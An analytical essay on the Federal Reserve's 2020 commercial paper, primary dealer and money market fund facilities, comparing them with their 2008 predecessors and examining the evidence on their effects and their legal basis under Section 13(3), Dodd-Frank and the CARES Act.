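The vehicle bought $4.285 billion of paper in total. Its holdings peaked at $4.3 billion in the week of 14 May 2020, according to *United States*, a Yale case study of the facility (Engbith 2022). Since the two figures are almost the same, companies must have made nearly all their sales in the first month, and hardly any can have sold again later. The extra rating agencies and dealers were added too late to affect much lending, though they would have mattered if the market had frozen again.

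The 2008 vehicle bought $144 billion in its first week and held nearly $350 billion at its peak in January 2009, more than a fifth of all commercial paper. The 2020 vehicle's holdings peaked at about 0.4 per cent of the market. The Treasury's equity in the 2020 vehicle was more than twice the value of everything it bought. The Treasury got all its equity back with $4.8 million in interest, and shared profits of $49.1 million with the New York Fed. The 2008 facility collected $849 million in fees, according to *CPFF Transaction Data*.

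Boyarchenko and colleagues argue that low usage does not mean the CPFF failed. An investor who buys three-month paper depends on someone else being willing to refinance the company three months later. If investors doubt that anyone will, they refuse to lend even to a sound company, and their refusal can cause the default they feared. Once the Fed promises to buy the next round of paper, lending is safer for investors and the company may never need the Fed, so the facility would buy no paper at all if the promise worked completely.

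The argument is sound but incomplete. Rates on the shortest paper did begin to fall at the announcement, weeks before the vehicle bought anything. But usage would also have been low if the facility was too expensive, or if other measures had already solved the problem. By the time the CPFF opened in April, top-rated nonfinancial companies were paying an average of 125 basis points over the swap rate in the market. At the facility's price of 110, the manufacturer would have saved only $37,500 on its $100 million sale, and it would first have had to pay the $400,000 fee. The companies that did use the CPFF probably faced much higher rates than the average or couldn't sell three-month paper at all. Some companies may also have stayed away because the Fed would later publish the names of the facility's users.

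Boyarchenko and colleagues give other reasons for the low usage. The market recovered faster than in 2008, and banks had more capital and were better able to provide back-up credit. Both would have reduced sales to the vehicle even if the CPFF had done nothing. They also concede that it is hard to know how much the later programmes for corporate and municipal debt contributed.

Their evidence on weaker borrowers is mixed. Three-month rates on second-tier paper, most of which the vehicle could not buy, did not return to normal until late summer. That fits with the CPFF having helped the companies it covered, but investors tend to avoid weaker borrowers for longer in any crisis. Top-rated companies in the industries that had lost the most jobs, such as airlines and hotels, were still issuing little paper long after their borrowing costs had fallen. They may have found money elsewhere or needed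 less of it, and the amount they sold to the Fed does not show which.

The May 2020 post on Liberty Street Economics, written by three of the article's four authors, had made a stronger claim, that the return to normal prices meant the facility was working. But in the latest figures it quoted, from mid-April, top-rated nonfinancial companies were still paying 111 basis points over the swap rate to borrow for three months, about six times the 2019 average. All four authors also worked for the bank that ran the CPFF. The article does not give the number of companies that paid the registration fee and then sold nothing to the facility. That number would be better evidence for its case, because those companies had paid for protection they turned out not to need.

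## How were the dealer and money fund facilities rebuilt?

Dealers and banks borrowed far more from the PDCF and MMLF than companies did from the CPFF. Dealers' PDCF loans peaked at more than $35 billion, and banks used MMLF loans to buy $58 billion of assets from money market funds. Neither facility needed a special purpose vehicle, because the Fed only lent money and the borrowers held the securities. The Fed kept the 2008 structure of both facilities and mainly changed how long dealers could borrow and what the funds could sell.

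### A dealer's loan

Suppose a dealer holds $100 million of corporate bonds that clients sold to it during the panic. It normally finances such bonds in tri-party repo. At a haircut of 3 per cent, it can borrow $97 million and must fund the other $3 million itself. If lenders raise the haircut to 6 per cent the next morning, it needs another $3 million at once. *The Federal Reserve's Primary Dealer Credit Facility* (Adrian, Burke and McAndrews, 2009) reports that haircuts on some agency mortgage securities doubled in the two weeks before the Fed created the original PDCF. A dealer that cannot find the extra cash has to sell securities, which lowers prices and gives lenders a reason to raise haircuts again.

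In a PDCF loan, the New York Fed takes the place of the private lender. The dealer asks its clearing bank for the money and assigns the bonds to the New York Fed's account there. The clearing bank checks that the bonds qualify, values them and applies the haircut. The New York Fed then sends the cash to the clearing bank, which credits the dealer. The New York Fed was already using this tri-party repo system for its own repo operations in 2008, and it used the system again for the 2020 PDCF.

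The dealer pays the discount window's primary credit rate. In late March 2020 this was 0.25 per cent, so borrowing $97 million for 90 days cost about $60,600. The spread over benchmark rates was wider than dealers paid in normal times, but much narrower than the market charged under stress. The loan is also made with recourse, so if the bonds lose value and the dealer does not repay, the New York Fed can claim the dealer's other assets. The Treasury put up no money to absorb losses on the PDCF, although it had done so for the CPFF.

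The Fed changed which collateral the PDCF accepted over time. When the facility opened in March 2008, dealers could pledge whatever the Fed accepted in its own market operations, plus other investment-grade debt. On 14 September, the day before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Fed widened the list to include some debt rated below investment grade. In 2020 the Fed went back to investment-grade debt but also accepted a broad range of shares. Banks cannot pledge shares at the discount window, but dealers routinely finance them in tri-party repo. According to Martin and McLaughlin, the Fed based the 2020 haircuts on those it applied to banks, but had to use a less detailed version because of limits in the clearing bank's systems.

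### Overnight loans become 90-day loans

The 2008 PDCF made only overnight loans, so a dealer that still needed the money had to ask again the next day. On the day it created the PDCF, the Federal Reserve also extended the maximum term of banks' discount window loans to 90 days. In March 2020 it offered banks 90 days again, and two days later it announced the same maximum for dealers. The new PDCF's maximum term therefore followed the 2020 discount window more closely than the 2008 PDCF.

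The longer term mattered because of the liquidity coverage ratio, which regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis. It requires large banking groups, which own many of the primary dealers, to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover their net outflows over 30 days of stress. An overnight loan brings in as much cash as a 60-day loan, but it falls due within the 30 days, so repaying it can add to those outflows.

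Dealers could also repay or renew their loans at any time, so they could always renew a 90-day loan before it had only 30 days left. The discount window had a further problem because the Fed's standard agreement let a Reserve Bank demand repayment at any time, which made it hard to treat a 90-day loan as lasting 90 days. According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on 15 March 2020 the Reserve Banks gave up this right for banks' term loans with more than 30 days left.

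In the 2020 PDCF, 96 per cent of the money dealers borrowed was for a week or longer, and 41 per cent was for more than 84 days. These figures may understate the use of longer loans, because a $1 billion overnight loan renewed four times would presumably add $5 billion to the total, while a $1 billion loan for a week would add only $1 billion.

But a 90-day loan carried the same interest rate as an overnight one and could be repaid at any time, so dealers had little reason to choose anything shorter. The 96 per cent is therefore weak evidence that an overnight facility would have failed. Better evidence comes from the repo market, where Martin and McLaughlin show that rates on one-month and three-month repo backed by corporate bonds and other nongovernment securities were under strain in early 2020. They conclude that the longer loans probably made the new PDCF more effective than an overnight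 facility would have been.

Dealers borrowed more than $30 billion within days of the opening. The weekly average peaked at more than $35 billion in the week ending 15 April, and borrowing had dropped substantially by mid-May. In 2008, borrowing peaked first at about $40 billion and later at more than $140 billion. The first peak is a fairer comparison because the Fed was accepting riskier collateral by the time of the second.

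The dollar figures also understate the relative size of PDCF lending in 2020, because the market had shrunk. Tri-party repo backed by nongovernment securities totaled about $340 billion in March 2020, down from $600 billion in August 2008. At its 2020 peak, PDCF lending equaled about a tenth of this market, compared with nearly a quarter after Lehman.

### What issuers gained from loans to dealers

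About a fifth of the collateral dealers pledged in spring 2020 was commercial paper or negotiable certificates of deposit (CDs), which are large, tradable deposits that banks sell to investors. Dealers usually buy these securities from the issuer and resell them, so a dealer short of cash may buy less or charge the issuer more.

Carlson and Macchiavelli (2021), in *Primary markets for short-term debt and the stabilizing effects of the PDCF*, tested whether the PDCF eased this problem. They matched confidential PDCF loan records with records of new commercial paper and CDs in March and April 2020, and compared securities that dealers had pledged for a new loan with those they had not pledged.

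Issuers sold more commercial paper when a dealer pledged it, and the link was stronger for second-tier paper than for top-rated paper. This matters because the CPFF could buy hardly any second-tier paper. Pledging had no reliable link to the rates issuers paid. Banks, by contrast, did not sell more of the CDs that dealers pledged, but they paid about 0.3 percentage points less on them, at a time when CDs paid 1.3 points over the swap rate on average.

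Issuers place about a fifth of commercial paper and CDs directly with investors, without a dealer. Carlson and Macchiavelli found no increase in issuance for pledged paper that had been placed directly. That fits their explanation that the PDCF helped issuers by helping the dealers who bought from them.

The study does not establish cause, because the size of an issue could explain the loan. A dealer that bought an unusually large issue would have more paper to finance and might be more likely to take it to the Fed. Carlson and Macchiavelli have evidence against another possibility, that dealers bought the highest-yielding securities and financed them cheaply at the Fed. If so, the pledged securities should have paid more, but the pledged CDs paid less.

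The method also leaves out any benefit the PDCF brought to the whole market. Dealers may have bought more freely because they knew they could borrow, even if they never did. Martin and McLaughlin cite O'Hara and Zhou's finding that dealers began rebuilding their bond inventories almost immediately after the PDCF was introduced. That study also covers a facility that bought corporate bonds, so it does not isolate the PDCF's effect.

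### How cash reached the money market funds

The two runs on prime funds were similar in speed as well as size. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Runs and Interventions in the Time of Covid-19* that institutional prime funds lost about 30 per cent of their assets in roughly two weeks both times. European-based prime funds that invest in dollars also lost $100 billion, or 27 per cent of their assets, in March 2020. Meanwhile, US government funds grew by 36 per cent in September 2008 and 31 per cent in March 2020.

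Prime funds had few ways to raise cash. If they used their liquid assets, they moved closer to the 30 per cent threshold that investors feared. They could hardly sell their commercial paper and CDs, because trading in both had almost stopped. The Fed could have lent to them directly, but Anadu and colleagues explain that this would have increased the funds' leverage and given investors another reason to run.

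If a fund with $100 million of assets and 100 million shares worth $1 each borrows $30 million to pay investors who withdraw, the holders of the remaining 70 million shares bear any loss on the full $100 million of assets. If those assets lose 0.4 per cent of their value, or $400,000, each share is worth about $0.994. That is below $0.995, the point at which a fund with a fixed share price breaks the buck. If the fund had sold $30 million of assets at full value instead, the same percentage loss would have left each share worth $0.996.

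The Fed therefore paid banks, in effect, to buy the assets. Suppose a money fund owns $30 million of commercial paper with 60 days left to run, which it bought at a yield of 1.75 per cent. It sells the paper to a bank at amortised cost (the original price plus the interest earned so far) instead of having to accept the much lower price a buyer might offer in a panic.

The bank pledges the paper to the Boston Fed and receives a loan for the full amount, due when the paper matures. The bank pays the primary credit rate plus 100 basis points, or 1.25 per cent in March 2020, and keeps the remaining half a percentage point of the paper's yield, which comes to $25,000 over 60 days.

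When the paper matures, the issuer pays the bank and the bank repays the Boston Fed. If the issuer defaults, the bank can surrender the paper and owe nothing more, because the loan is non-recourse. The Federal Reserve told Congress that it would bear this risk itself. The Treasury promised up to $10 billion of protection from its Exchange Stabilization Fund, which it used in 2020 to absorb the first losses on some facilities. Borrowers repaid every loan in full, as they had with the AMLF.

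Banks would lose money on paper that yielded less than 1.25 per cent, unless the fund accepted a lower price. Most of the paper that funds had bought in January probably yielded at least that much, because the Fed's target rate was then between 1.5 and 1.75 per cent. Li and colleagues found signs that the threshold also affected new issues. After the MMLF opened, issuers that relied more on money funds sold more new commercial paper, but only at yields above 1.25 per cent. Funds seem to have preferred paper they could later sell through the facility without a loss.

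### The capital rule

The purchase also expanded the bank's balance sheet. The leverage ratio requires banks to fund part of their assets with shareholders' capital, even when the assets are very safe. At a required ratio of 5 per cent, buying $30 million of commercial paper would tie up $1.5 million of capital, even though the bank took no credit risk. In March 2020 companies were drawing on their credit lines, so banks had other uses for that capital.

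On 19 March, the day after the MMLF announcement and before the facility opened, the Fed and two other federal bank regulators issued a rule that let banks leave these purchases out of their capital ratios. The regulators did not make a similar change to the liquidity coverage ratio until 5 May, twelve days after the MMLF's last loan. That change could help banks with the loans they already had, but it came too late to encourage new ones.

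### What the Fed changed from the AMLF

The 2020 facility kept the same chain of fund, bank and Boston Fed, but several of its terms differed. *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of their study, gives more detail on the 2008 terms.

| Term | AMLF | MMLF |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Asset-backed commercial paper | Commercial paper of both kinds and government securities, with municipal debt and CDs added later |
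| Sellers | Prime funds | Prime funds, plus tax-exempt funds from 20 March |
| Interest rate | Primary credit rate | Primary credit rate plus 0, 25 or 100 basis points, depending on the asset |
| Longest loan | 120 days for banks, 270 days for other borrowers | 12 months |
| Minimum withdrawals from the fund | None at first, then a test from June 2009 | None |
| Total purchases | About $200 billion | $58 billion |
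| Purchases relative to the funds' assets | About 10 per cent | Just under 8 per cent |

The Board charged a higher interest rate on commercial paper, following its practice of setting a penalty rate on emergency loans so that borrowers repay them quickly. The rate had less effect on repayment here because each loan ended when the paper matured. But it did discourage banks from buying the paper that was easiest to sell elsewhere.

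As with the CPFF, the Fed left out a condition it had added late to the old facility. From June 2009, a fund could use the AMLF only if investors had withdrawn at least 5 per cent of its assets in a day, or 10 per cent within five business days. Markets had improved by then, and the Fed wanted to limit use of the facility. In March 2020 the condition would have made some funds wait until the run had already damaged them.

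### Widening the list of assets

The AMLF's list of eligible collateral suited 2008, when asset-backed paper was the main worry, but by 2020 it was too narrow. At the end of February, the prime funds that later used the MMLF held on average only 12.5 per cent of their assets in asset-backed paper, compared with 35 per cent in unsecured commercial paper and 26 per cent in CDs.

The first version of the MMLF, announced on 18 March, covered unsecured commercial paper and government securities. On 20 March the Fed added short-term municipal debt and admitted the tax-exempt funds that specialise in it. On 23 March, the day the facility opened, the Fed announced that banks could also pledge CDs and variable-rate demand notes as collateral from 25 March. These notes are a form of municipal debt that investors can usually sell back within a day or a week.

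The delay in accepting CDs may have increased withdrawals from prime funds. Institutional prime funds lost another 11 per cent of their assets between the MMLF's announcement and its opening. Li and colleagues suggest that investors may have doubted whether the MMLF would work, and point out that it did not yet cover CDs. Domestic prime funds lost $28 billion from 23 March to the end of the month, more than half of it in the first two days, before banks could pledge CDs.

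On 25 March funds sold $18 billion of assets through the facility, more than on any other day. Certificates of deposit (CDs) made up 53 per cent of these sales, or about $9.5 billion. This large share suggests that funds had been waiting to sell CDs, though some of the increase in sales could have come from banks getting used to a new facility. CDs also tied up the funds' money for longest. At the end of February the average CD in a prime fund had 117 days left to run, compared with 100 days for unsecured commercial paper and 74 for asset-backed paper.

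Banks bought $58 billion of assets over the life of the MMLF, of which 44 per cent was asset-backed paper, 36 per cent CDs and 18 per cent unsecured commercial paper. The AMLF's 2008 list covered only asset-backed paper, so it would have let banks buy only about $26 billion of that total. The list was still useful, because asset-backed paper was the largest category even though the funds held relatively little of it. The MMLF also accepted government securities, which turned out to be unnecessary. According to Li and colleagues, prime funds sold none of them through the facility because they could already turn them into cash.

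Nine banks and bank holding companies borrowed from the MMLF, and 47 of the 95 domestic prime funds sold assets to them. The funds that used the facility had lost an average of 19 per cent of their assets between 6 and 20 March, while the others had gained about 3 per cent. For each additional $1 billion that investors withdrew before the facility opened, an institutional fund sold about $337 million more through it. This pattern fits the facility's purpose of helping funds in trouble, but it does not show that the sales stopped the run.

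### Did the MMLF stop the run?

Withdrawals slowed soon after the Fed announced the MMLF. In April, investors put $47 billion back into domestic prime funds, about a third of what they had withdrawn. But the Fed was running many other measures at the same time, so the MMLF's contribution cannot be determined from the timing alone.

To get around this problem, Anadu and colleagues compared funds with each other. They reasoned that the MMLF would have helped funds more if those funds held more hard-to-sell assets. They measured the share of each fund's assets held in commercial paper, CDs and variable-rate demand notes in December 2019, before the run could affect it. Then they tracked the funds' daily flows from January to April 2020, controlling for lasting differences between funds and for anything that affected all funds equally on a given day.

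Suppose one institutional fund had 50 per cent of its assets in these securities and another had 60 per cent. After the MMLF opened, the second fund's daily net flow would have improved by 0.4 percentage points more than the first's, through larger inflows or smaller outflows. Over 20 business days, the difference comes to 8 per cent of the fund's assets, which is large compared with the 33 per cent that institutional funds lost in the run. The researchers found no such effect for retail funds, whose withdrawals had not depended on the funds' liquidity, or for European-based funds, which could not use the MMLF.

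The comparison removes the effect of any help that all funds received equally, but other Fed programmes may also have helped some funds more than others. The CPFF gave investors more confidence in commercial paper, and the PDCF made it easier for dealers to finance both commercial paper and CDs. Funds that held more of these securities would have gained from those programmes too, so the programmes may account for part of the 0.4 points. The results were similar when the start date was 18 March or 25 March instead of 23 March. The finding therefore depends less on one date, but this also means the study cannot separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the lending.

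Li and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Board, better tested whether the other programmes explain the recovery by comparing US institutional prime funds with the European-based ones, which held much the same assets and had suffered a similar run. If a general improvement in the markets had ended the run, both groups should have recovered together. In the first week after the MMLF opened, daily flows at the US funds improved by about 2 percentage points, while the European-based funds showed no improvement until the second week, when they caught up. The comparison isn't perfect because the two groups have different investors, but neither the CPFF nor the PDCF obviously explains the gap.

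They also found that funds holding more MMLF-eligible CDs recovered more strongly, while the amount of eligible commercial paper made no reliable difference. This makes the CPFF an unlikely explanation for the recovery, since it did not buy CDs. It also suggests that widening the list of eligible assets helped the funds more than the part the Fed had copied from the AMLF.

The evidence on interest rates is less clear. Anadu and colleagues found that in the month after the MMLF opened, rates on second-tier commercial paper, which the facility did not cover, fell by about 0.9 percentage points less than rates on top-rated paper. But investors also avoid riskier borrowers when markets are volatile. When the researchers allowed for this, the gap shrank to between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and for overnight paper it was no longer statistically significant. They ran a similar test on bank deposits, which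 the CPFF did not cover. Among deposits maturing within a week, rates on non-tradable deposits, which did not qualify for the MMLF, fell by about 0.2 points less than rates on tradable ones. Dealers could also pledge tradable CDs to the PDCF, so this difference may not be due to the MMLF alone.

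## Which legal work carried over, and which had to be redone?

All three facilities relied on Section 13(3), which Congress rewrote between the two crises. In 2020 the Fed's lawyers could reuse their 2008 argument that the Fed may lend to a whole market as well as to a single firm. Showing that the loans were safe enough was harder because the new law was stricter about losses. Treasury money met this requirement for the CPFF and the MMLF, although the Treasury's authority to provide it was doubtful until Congress acted.

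### The law in 2008

In 2008, Section 13(3) allowed a Reserve Bank to "discount" notes for any "individual, partnership, or corporation" (quoted in Sastry 2018). Discounting a note means paying cash now for a written promise to pay later. The Federal Reserve counts four main conditions on this power. Circumstances had to be unusual and exigent, and at least five Board members had to approve. The Reserve Bank needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks. The loan had to be "indorsed or otherwise secured" to the Reserve Bank's satisfaction, meaning that a guarantor or collateral had to back it.

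Congress wrote Section 13(3) for a much simpler economy. During the Depression, the Fed lent about $1.5 million under it, to borrowers including a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer, according to *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, 2018). Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt were the chief lawyers of the Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury in 2008, so they know the reasoning well but are also defending their own decisions.

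Two later amendments made the power more useful. Congress first required both a guarantee and collateral, but from 1935 it accepted either. In 1991 it dropped a rule that limited the Fed to notes with an agricultural, industrial or commercial purpose. The stock market crash of 1987 prompted this change, which was meant to let the Fed lend to securities dealers in an emergency. Without it, the PDCF would have been hard to justify.

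Even the vote was difficult at first. When Bear Stearns needed money on Friday 14 March 2008, the Board had only five members, and one was travelling and could not be reached. The other four approved the loan unanimously, using an exception to the voting rules that Congress had added after the attacks of September 2001.

The wording still seemed to describe one loan to one borrower. *The Federal Reserve and the Crisis of 2020* (Menand 2021) describes how the Board in 1932 made each applicant list the banks that had refused it and the dates. Reserve Banks also tried to find another bank to make the loan. They could hardly have searched for another bank for every issuer of commercial paper in October 2008.

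The Fed's lawyers therefore judged whether borrowers could get adequate credit from banks by using evidence about each market as a whole, such as falling volumes, rising rates and reports from participants. They judged whether circumstances were "unusual and exigent" by looking at the economy and the market's role in it. Both conditions were still in the law in 2020, and the Fed could support them with the same kind of evidence. It also had each CPFF issuer certify that it could not get adequate credit from banks.

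The law did not specify how much security was enough. Alvarez and colleagues reasoned that Section 13(3) authorised credit, not gifts, so a Reserve Bank had to reasonably expect full repayment. By their account, this is why the Fed could not rescue Lehman. Lehman needed either an unlimited guarantee of its trading obligations or a very large loan. Nobody would guarantee that the Fed would be repaid, and other firms had found large losses in Lehman's assets. AIG could at least pledge shares in its insurance subsidiaries.

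### How unsecured paper became a secured loan

PDCF and AMLF borrowers gave the Fed collateral. The CPFF was harder to justify legally because most of the commercial paper it was meant to buy was unsecured.

The Fed first planned a vehicle that private investors would own. They would take the first losses, and the Fed would lend to the vehicle against its commercial paper. But the panic that had driven investors out of commercial paper also kept them from putting money into the vehicle.

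The lawyers then reconsidered the word "indorsed". Someone who indorses a note promises to pay if the borrower does not, which is a kind of insurance. They concluded that a pool of insurance money could serve the same purpose. Every issuer would pay a fee, and issuers of unsecured paper would also pay a surcharge, which the Fed set according to the losses it expected. The vehicle would keep the money to cover defaults, so all issuers would share the cost if one failed.

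The New York Fed was then lending to a vehicle that held both the companies' promises to pay and the pool of fees, so it could treat the loan as secured. Asset-backed paper was easier to justify because it already had collateral.

The pool was small compared with the amounts at risk. At 100 basis points a year, the surcharge on $1 billion of three-month paper brought in about $2.5 million. To cover a $1 billion loss from surcharges alone, the vehicle would have had to buy $400 billion of unsecured paper, more than it ever held at one time. The vehicle also collected interest and registration fees, and creditors usually recover something after a default. Even so, the argument depended on top-rated issuers very rarely defaulting.

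Posner argues in *What Legal Authority Does the Fed Need During a Financial Crisis?* that the Fed, the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repeatedly acted without legal authority in 2008. According to Alvarez and colleagues, only the AIG rescue led to a lawsuit, so no court has ruled on the insurance argument for the CPFF. When Congress rewrote the law, it kept the Fed's power to create facilities for whole markets. That suggests Congress accepted such facilities in general, but it is little evidence of its view of the CPFF's fee pool.

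### What Congress and the Fed changed

The Dodd-Frank Act's changes to Section 13(3) took effect on 21 July 2010 (Federal Reserve 2015). The section, as published by the Federal Reserve, now refers to "any participant in any program or facility with broad-based eligibility" instead of "individual, partnership, or corporation". A facility must provide liquidity to the financial system. It may not aid a failing financial company, and insolvent firms may not borrow from it. The security for its loans must be sufficient to protect taxpayers from losses, and the Reserve Bank must assign a lending value to all collateral.

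Congress left the detailed rules to the Fed, which proposed them in January 2014, adopted them at the end of November 2015 and published them that December as part of Regulation A, which governs its lending. They require a facility to have at least five eligible borrowers. In a letter to Senator David Vitter, the Federal Reserve (2015) pointed out that the restrictions in the Act itself had applied since it passed.

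Regulation A also defines insolvency more broadly than bankruptcy. The ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending* (2015) notes that the definition covers borrowers who failed to pay undisputed debts in the previous 90 days. If a borrower lies about its solvency, the Fed must demand immediate repayment and refer the case to law enforcement.

Every loan must carry a penalty rate. According to a Federal Reserve Board staff memo (2015), a facility may run for up to a year at first, and the Board must review every six months whether to close it. Each renewal can also last up to a year and needs a Board vote and the Treasury Secretary's approval.

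Under *Availability and terms of credit* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), the Secretary must also approve a facility before the Fed establishes it. The rule gives the Board seven days to send two congressional committees an explanation of the emergency, the market it wants to help, the intended effect and the terms.

Several of these rules formalized what the Fed had already done in 2008, when it consulted the Treasury and set some rates high enough to discourage borrowing once markets recovered. Alvarez and colleagues think the requirements for Treasury approval and adequate collateral codified the Fed's earlier approach. If they are right, the Fed mainly lost the power to lend to a single failing firm, as it had to Bear Stearns and AIG. It could still lend to dealers or commercial paper issuers as a class.

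### Testing the 2008 designs

The table applies the main new conditions to the 2008 designs.

| Condition | PDCF | AMLF | CPFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad-based eligibility | Met | Met | Met |
| Security that protects taxpayers | Met through haircuts and recourse | Doubtful, so the Treasury added protection | Doubtful, so the Treasury added protection |
| Penalty rate | Met | Higher rate for most assets in 2020 | Met |
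| Solvent borrowers only | New requirement | New requirement | New requirement, which issuers certified |
| Approval by the Treasury Secretary | New requirement | New requirement | New requirement |
| Report to Congress within seven days | New requirement | New requirement | New requirement |

The PDCF needed the least legal work because its loans were already well secured. The Fed's lawyers mainly had to meet the new rules on approval, solvency and reporting.

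The money fund facility also needed exceptions to two sets of banking rules. The Federal Reserve's *Board announces final rules pertaining to the Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market* (2009) finalized two temporary exceptions for banks that used the AMLF, one from capital requirements and the other from sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act, which restrict a bank's dealings with its affiliates. Those restrictions matter when a bank buys commercial paper from a money fund in the same corporate group.

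The 2009 capital exceptions were probably a useful model in March 2020, when regulators issued a similar one the day after announcing the MMLF. But they were for asset-backed paper, and the MMLF accepted many more kinds of asset, so lawyers would have had to change more than the dates.

Michael Held, the New York Fed's general counsel in 2020, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that the Fed tried to follow both the letter and the spirit of the new law. In 2008 it had made several exceptions to the older Regulation A. Held said officials would have sought exceptions again if they had needed other types of lending, but they didn't.

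### Why two facilities had Treasury money

By June 2020 the Treasury had pledged $215 billion to the Fed's emergency programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service. The CPFF and the MMLF had $10 billion each, and the PDCF had none.

This is because the facilities had different protection against losses from a default. Under the PDCF, the New York Fed would lose money only if a dealer failed to pay and its collateral and other assets together did not cover the debt. MMLF loans were non-recourse and covered the full value of the paper, so the Boston Fed would bear the loss if an issuer failed. The CPFF's vehicle would have only an unsecured claim on a failed company.

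But the AMLF had made the same kind of non-recourse loans in 2008 with no money from the Treasury. The original CPFF had relied on its fees to cover losses, with no formal Treasury promise to absorb them. Why did the Fed want more protection in 2020, when commercial paper was not obviously riskier?

Menand thinks the new law is probably the reason. He argues that a facility such as the CPFF, which was legal in 2008, may no longer be legal unless the Treasury or a private firm backs it. The Act requires the Board to adopt policies "designed to ensure" that taxpayers are protected. Menand rejects the reading that these policies need only exist, because it would let the Fed run facilities that it expected to lose money.

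His view fits the different treatment of the three facilities, but it does not prove that the law required $10 billion for each. Alvarez and colleagues say the Fed already had to expect full repayment in 2008. They argue that the 2010 wording was not much stricter, and that a large enough pool of fees might have sufficed again. Top-rated issuers rarely default, and the 2020 CPFF still charged fees. The Fed did not have to settle the question because the Treasury was willing to help.

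Officials' recollections support the general explanation but are vague about the details. Held agreed when the Yale interviewer suggested that the CPFF and MMLF money served as collateral for unsecured lending, but he did not know why the MMLF had a guarantee while the CPFF had equity. Daleep Singh, who ran the New York Fed's Markets Group, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that officials were content with a guarantee because they thought the MMLF's top-rated paper was very unlikely to default. The Treasury moved $1.5 billion of its promised $10 billion into an account at the Fed and left the rest as a commitment.

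### The Treasury's own legal problem

The money came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934 to let the Treasury steady the dollar against foreign currencies. The law lets the Treasury Secretary "deal in" gold, foreign exchange, and other instruments of credit and securities, consistent with a stable system of exchange rates. Menand doubts that this covers buying equity in a Fed vehicle. The equity does not trade on any market, and the CPFF lent dollars to companies that owed dollars.

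The Treasury had already stretched this power in 2008, when it used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee investors' money in money market funds. Its lawyers argued that a run would force money market funds to sell assets at low prices, which would damage the economy and weaken the dollar. Congress let that guarantee continue but prohibited the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for another.

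The prohibition was a particular problem for the MMLF. The Treasury's $10 billion protected the Fed, not the funds' investors, so the MMLF was not formally a guarantee of money fund shares. But its purpose was to support the funds, which, according to Menand, the 2008 prohibition appears to forbid.

Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March 2020, ten days after the Fed announced the CPFF and four days after the MMLF opened. The Act suspended the prohibition until the end of the year. It also put $500 billion into the Exchange Stabilization Fund and made the fund available for the Act's purposes. Menand concludes that the law as a whole then allowed the Treasury to support the MMLF, and arguably the CPFF too, but that this is not certain because Congress never directly said the fund could back these two facilities.

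So for several days the Fed relied on Treasury promises with a doubtful legal basis. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the 2008 templates had a gap, because the AMLF had no Treasury backing and its papers therefore didn't cover it.

### The approval that officials had feared

When Congress was debating Dodd-Frank, some people worried that requiring Treasury approval would bring politics into emergency lending. Held recalled those fears and said of the 2020 response, "None of that occurred." He said the Treasury and the Fed were in contact every day, and senior officials on both sides worked through the details of term sheets. They also discussed smaller changes that did not need a formal vote.

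The public record for the CPFF fits his account. The U.S. Treasury's *Statement from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin* (2020), released on 17 March, the day of the Fed's announcement, reported that Mnuchin had just sent Fed chair Jerome Powell a letter of approval.

A letter sent on the day does not show how long the two sides took to agree on its contents. Singh said that coordination "may have slowed the pace of implementation", but this is weak evidence that the CPFF, PDCF or MMLF was delayed, because he was talking about the whole response, including new facilities with more complicated terms and CARES Act money.

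Held's evidence is also limited because he was one step removed from the conversations between Powell and Mnuchin, and because in March the Fed and the Treasury both wanted to lend as soon as possible. The approval requirement was more likely to cause trouble when they disagreed, as they did later in the year. The Treasury wanted lending through the five facilities that had CARES Act money to stop at the end of 2020. Singh thought this was premature while the virus was still spreading. Under Regulation A, the Fed could not renew a facility without the Secretary's approval.

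The CPFF, PDCF and MMLF were not part of that dispute. Both sides agreed that they would continue until the end of March 2021.

### Powers that had closed by 2020

Officials in 2020 could not repeat everything the government had done in 2008. The authority Congress granted in October 2008 to buy troubled assets and put capital into banks had expired in 2010. The Fed could no longer rescue an individual firm. The Treasury could not guarantee money market funds, and the FDIC needed permission from Congress to guarantee bank debt for the whole industry.

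The Treasury's guarantee had been simple for investors to understand. Participating funds paid a premium, and the Treasury agreed to buy assets from them at amortised cost so that the funds could pay investors who wanted to leave. The programme initially ran for three months, and the Treasury later extended it to 30 April 2009.

The FDIC's guarantee helped banks issue new debt when investors were afraid to buy it. The agency relied on a new reading of its power to act when a bank failure threatened the whole financial system. Dodd-Frank then barred the agency from creating another such programme without approval from Congress.

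The CARES Act restored the power to offer both guarantees until the end of 2020. It limited the money market fund guarantee to the value of an investor's account on the day before the guarantee began, so investors could not get government protection by moving new money into a fund. Neither agency used this power. Banks were much stronger than in 2008, and withdrawals from prime funds had already slowed after the MMLF opened.

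Alvarez and colleagues were too pessimistic when they warned in 2018 that the prohibition left the Treasury with no emergency tools for a future crisis. The Treasury still used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, but to protect Fed facilities instead of investors. Alvarez and colleagues were right, though, that Congress would have to act during the next crisis. Both the reopened guarantees and the clearest authority for the Treasury's support came from a law that Congress wrote after the panic had begun.

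### After December 2020

In December 2020 Congress imposed new limits through the Consolidated Appropriations Act. Steven Kelly, who interviewed Singh for Yale, summarised the main one as barring the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to support facilities that are "the same as" those that had received CARES Act money, except for TALF, the facility for loan-backed securities.

This affects the 2020 facilities for corporate bonds, for cities and states, and for small and medium-sized businesses. Kelly pointed out that Congress had not barred the Fed from running similar facilities without Treasury money, though the Fed would then have to manage its risks more tightly. Congress also did not specify how much a new facility would have to differ to avoid being "the same". Singh did not describe any Fed plan for working within these limits.

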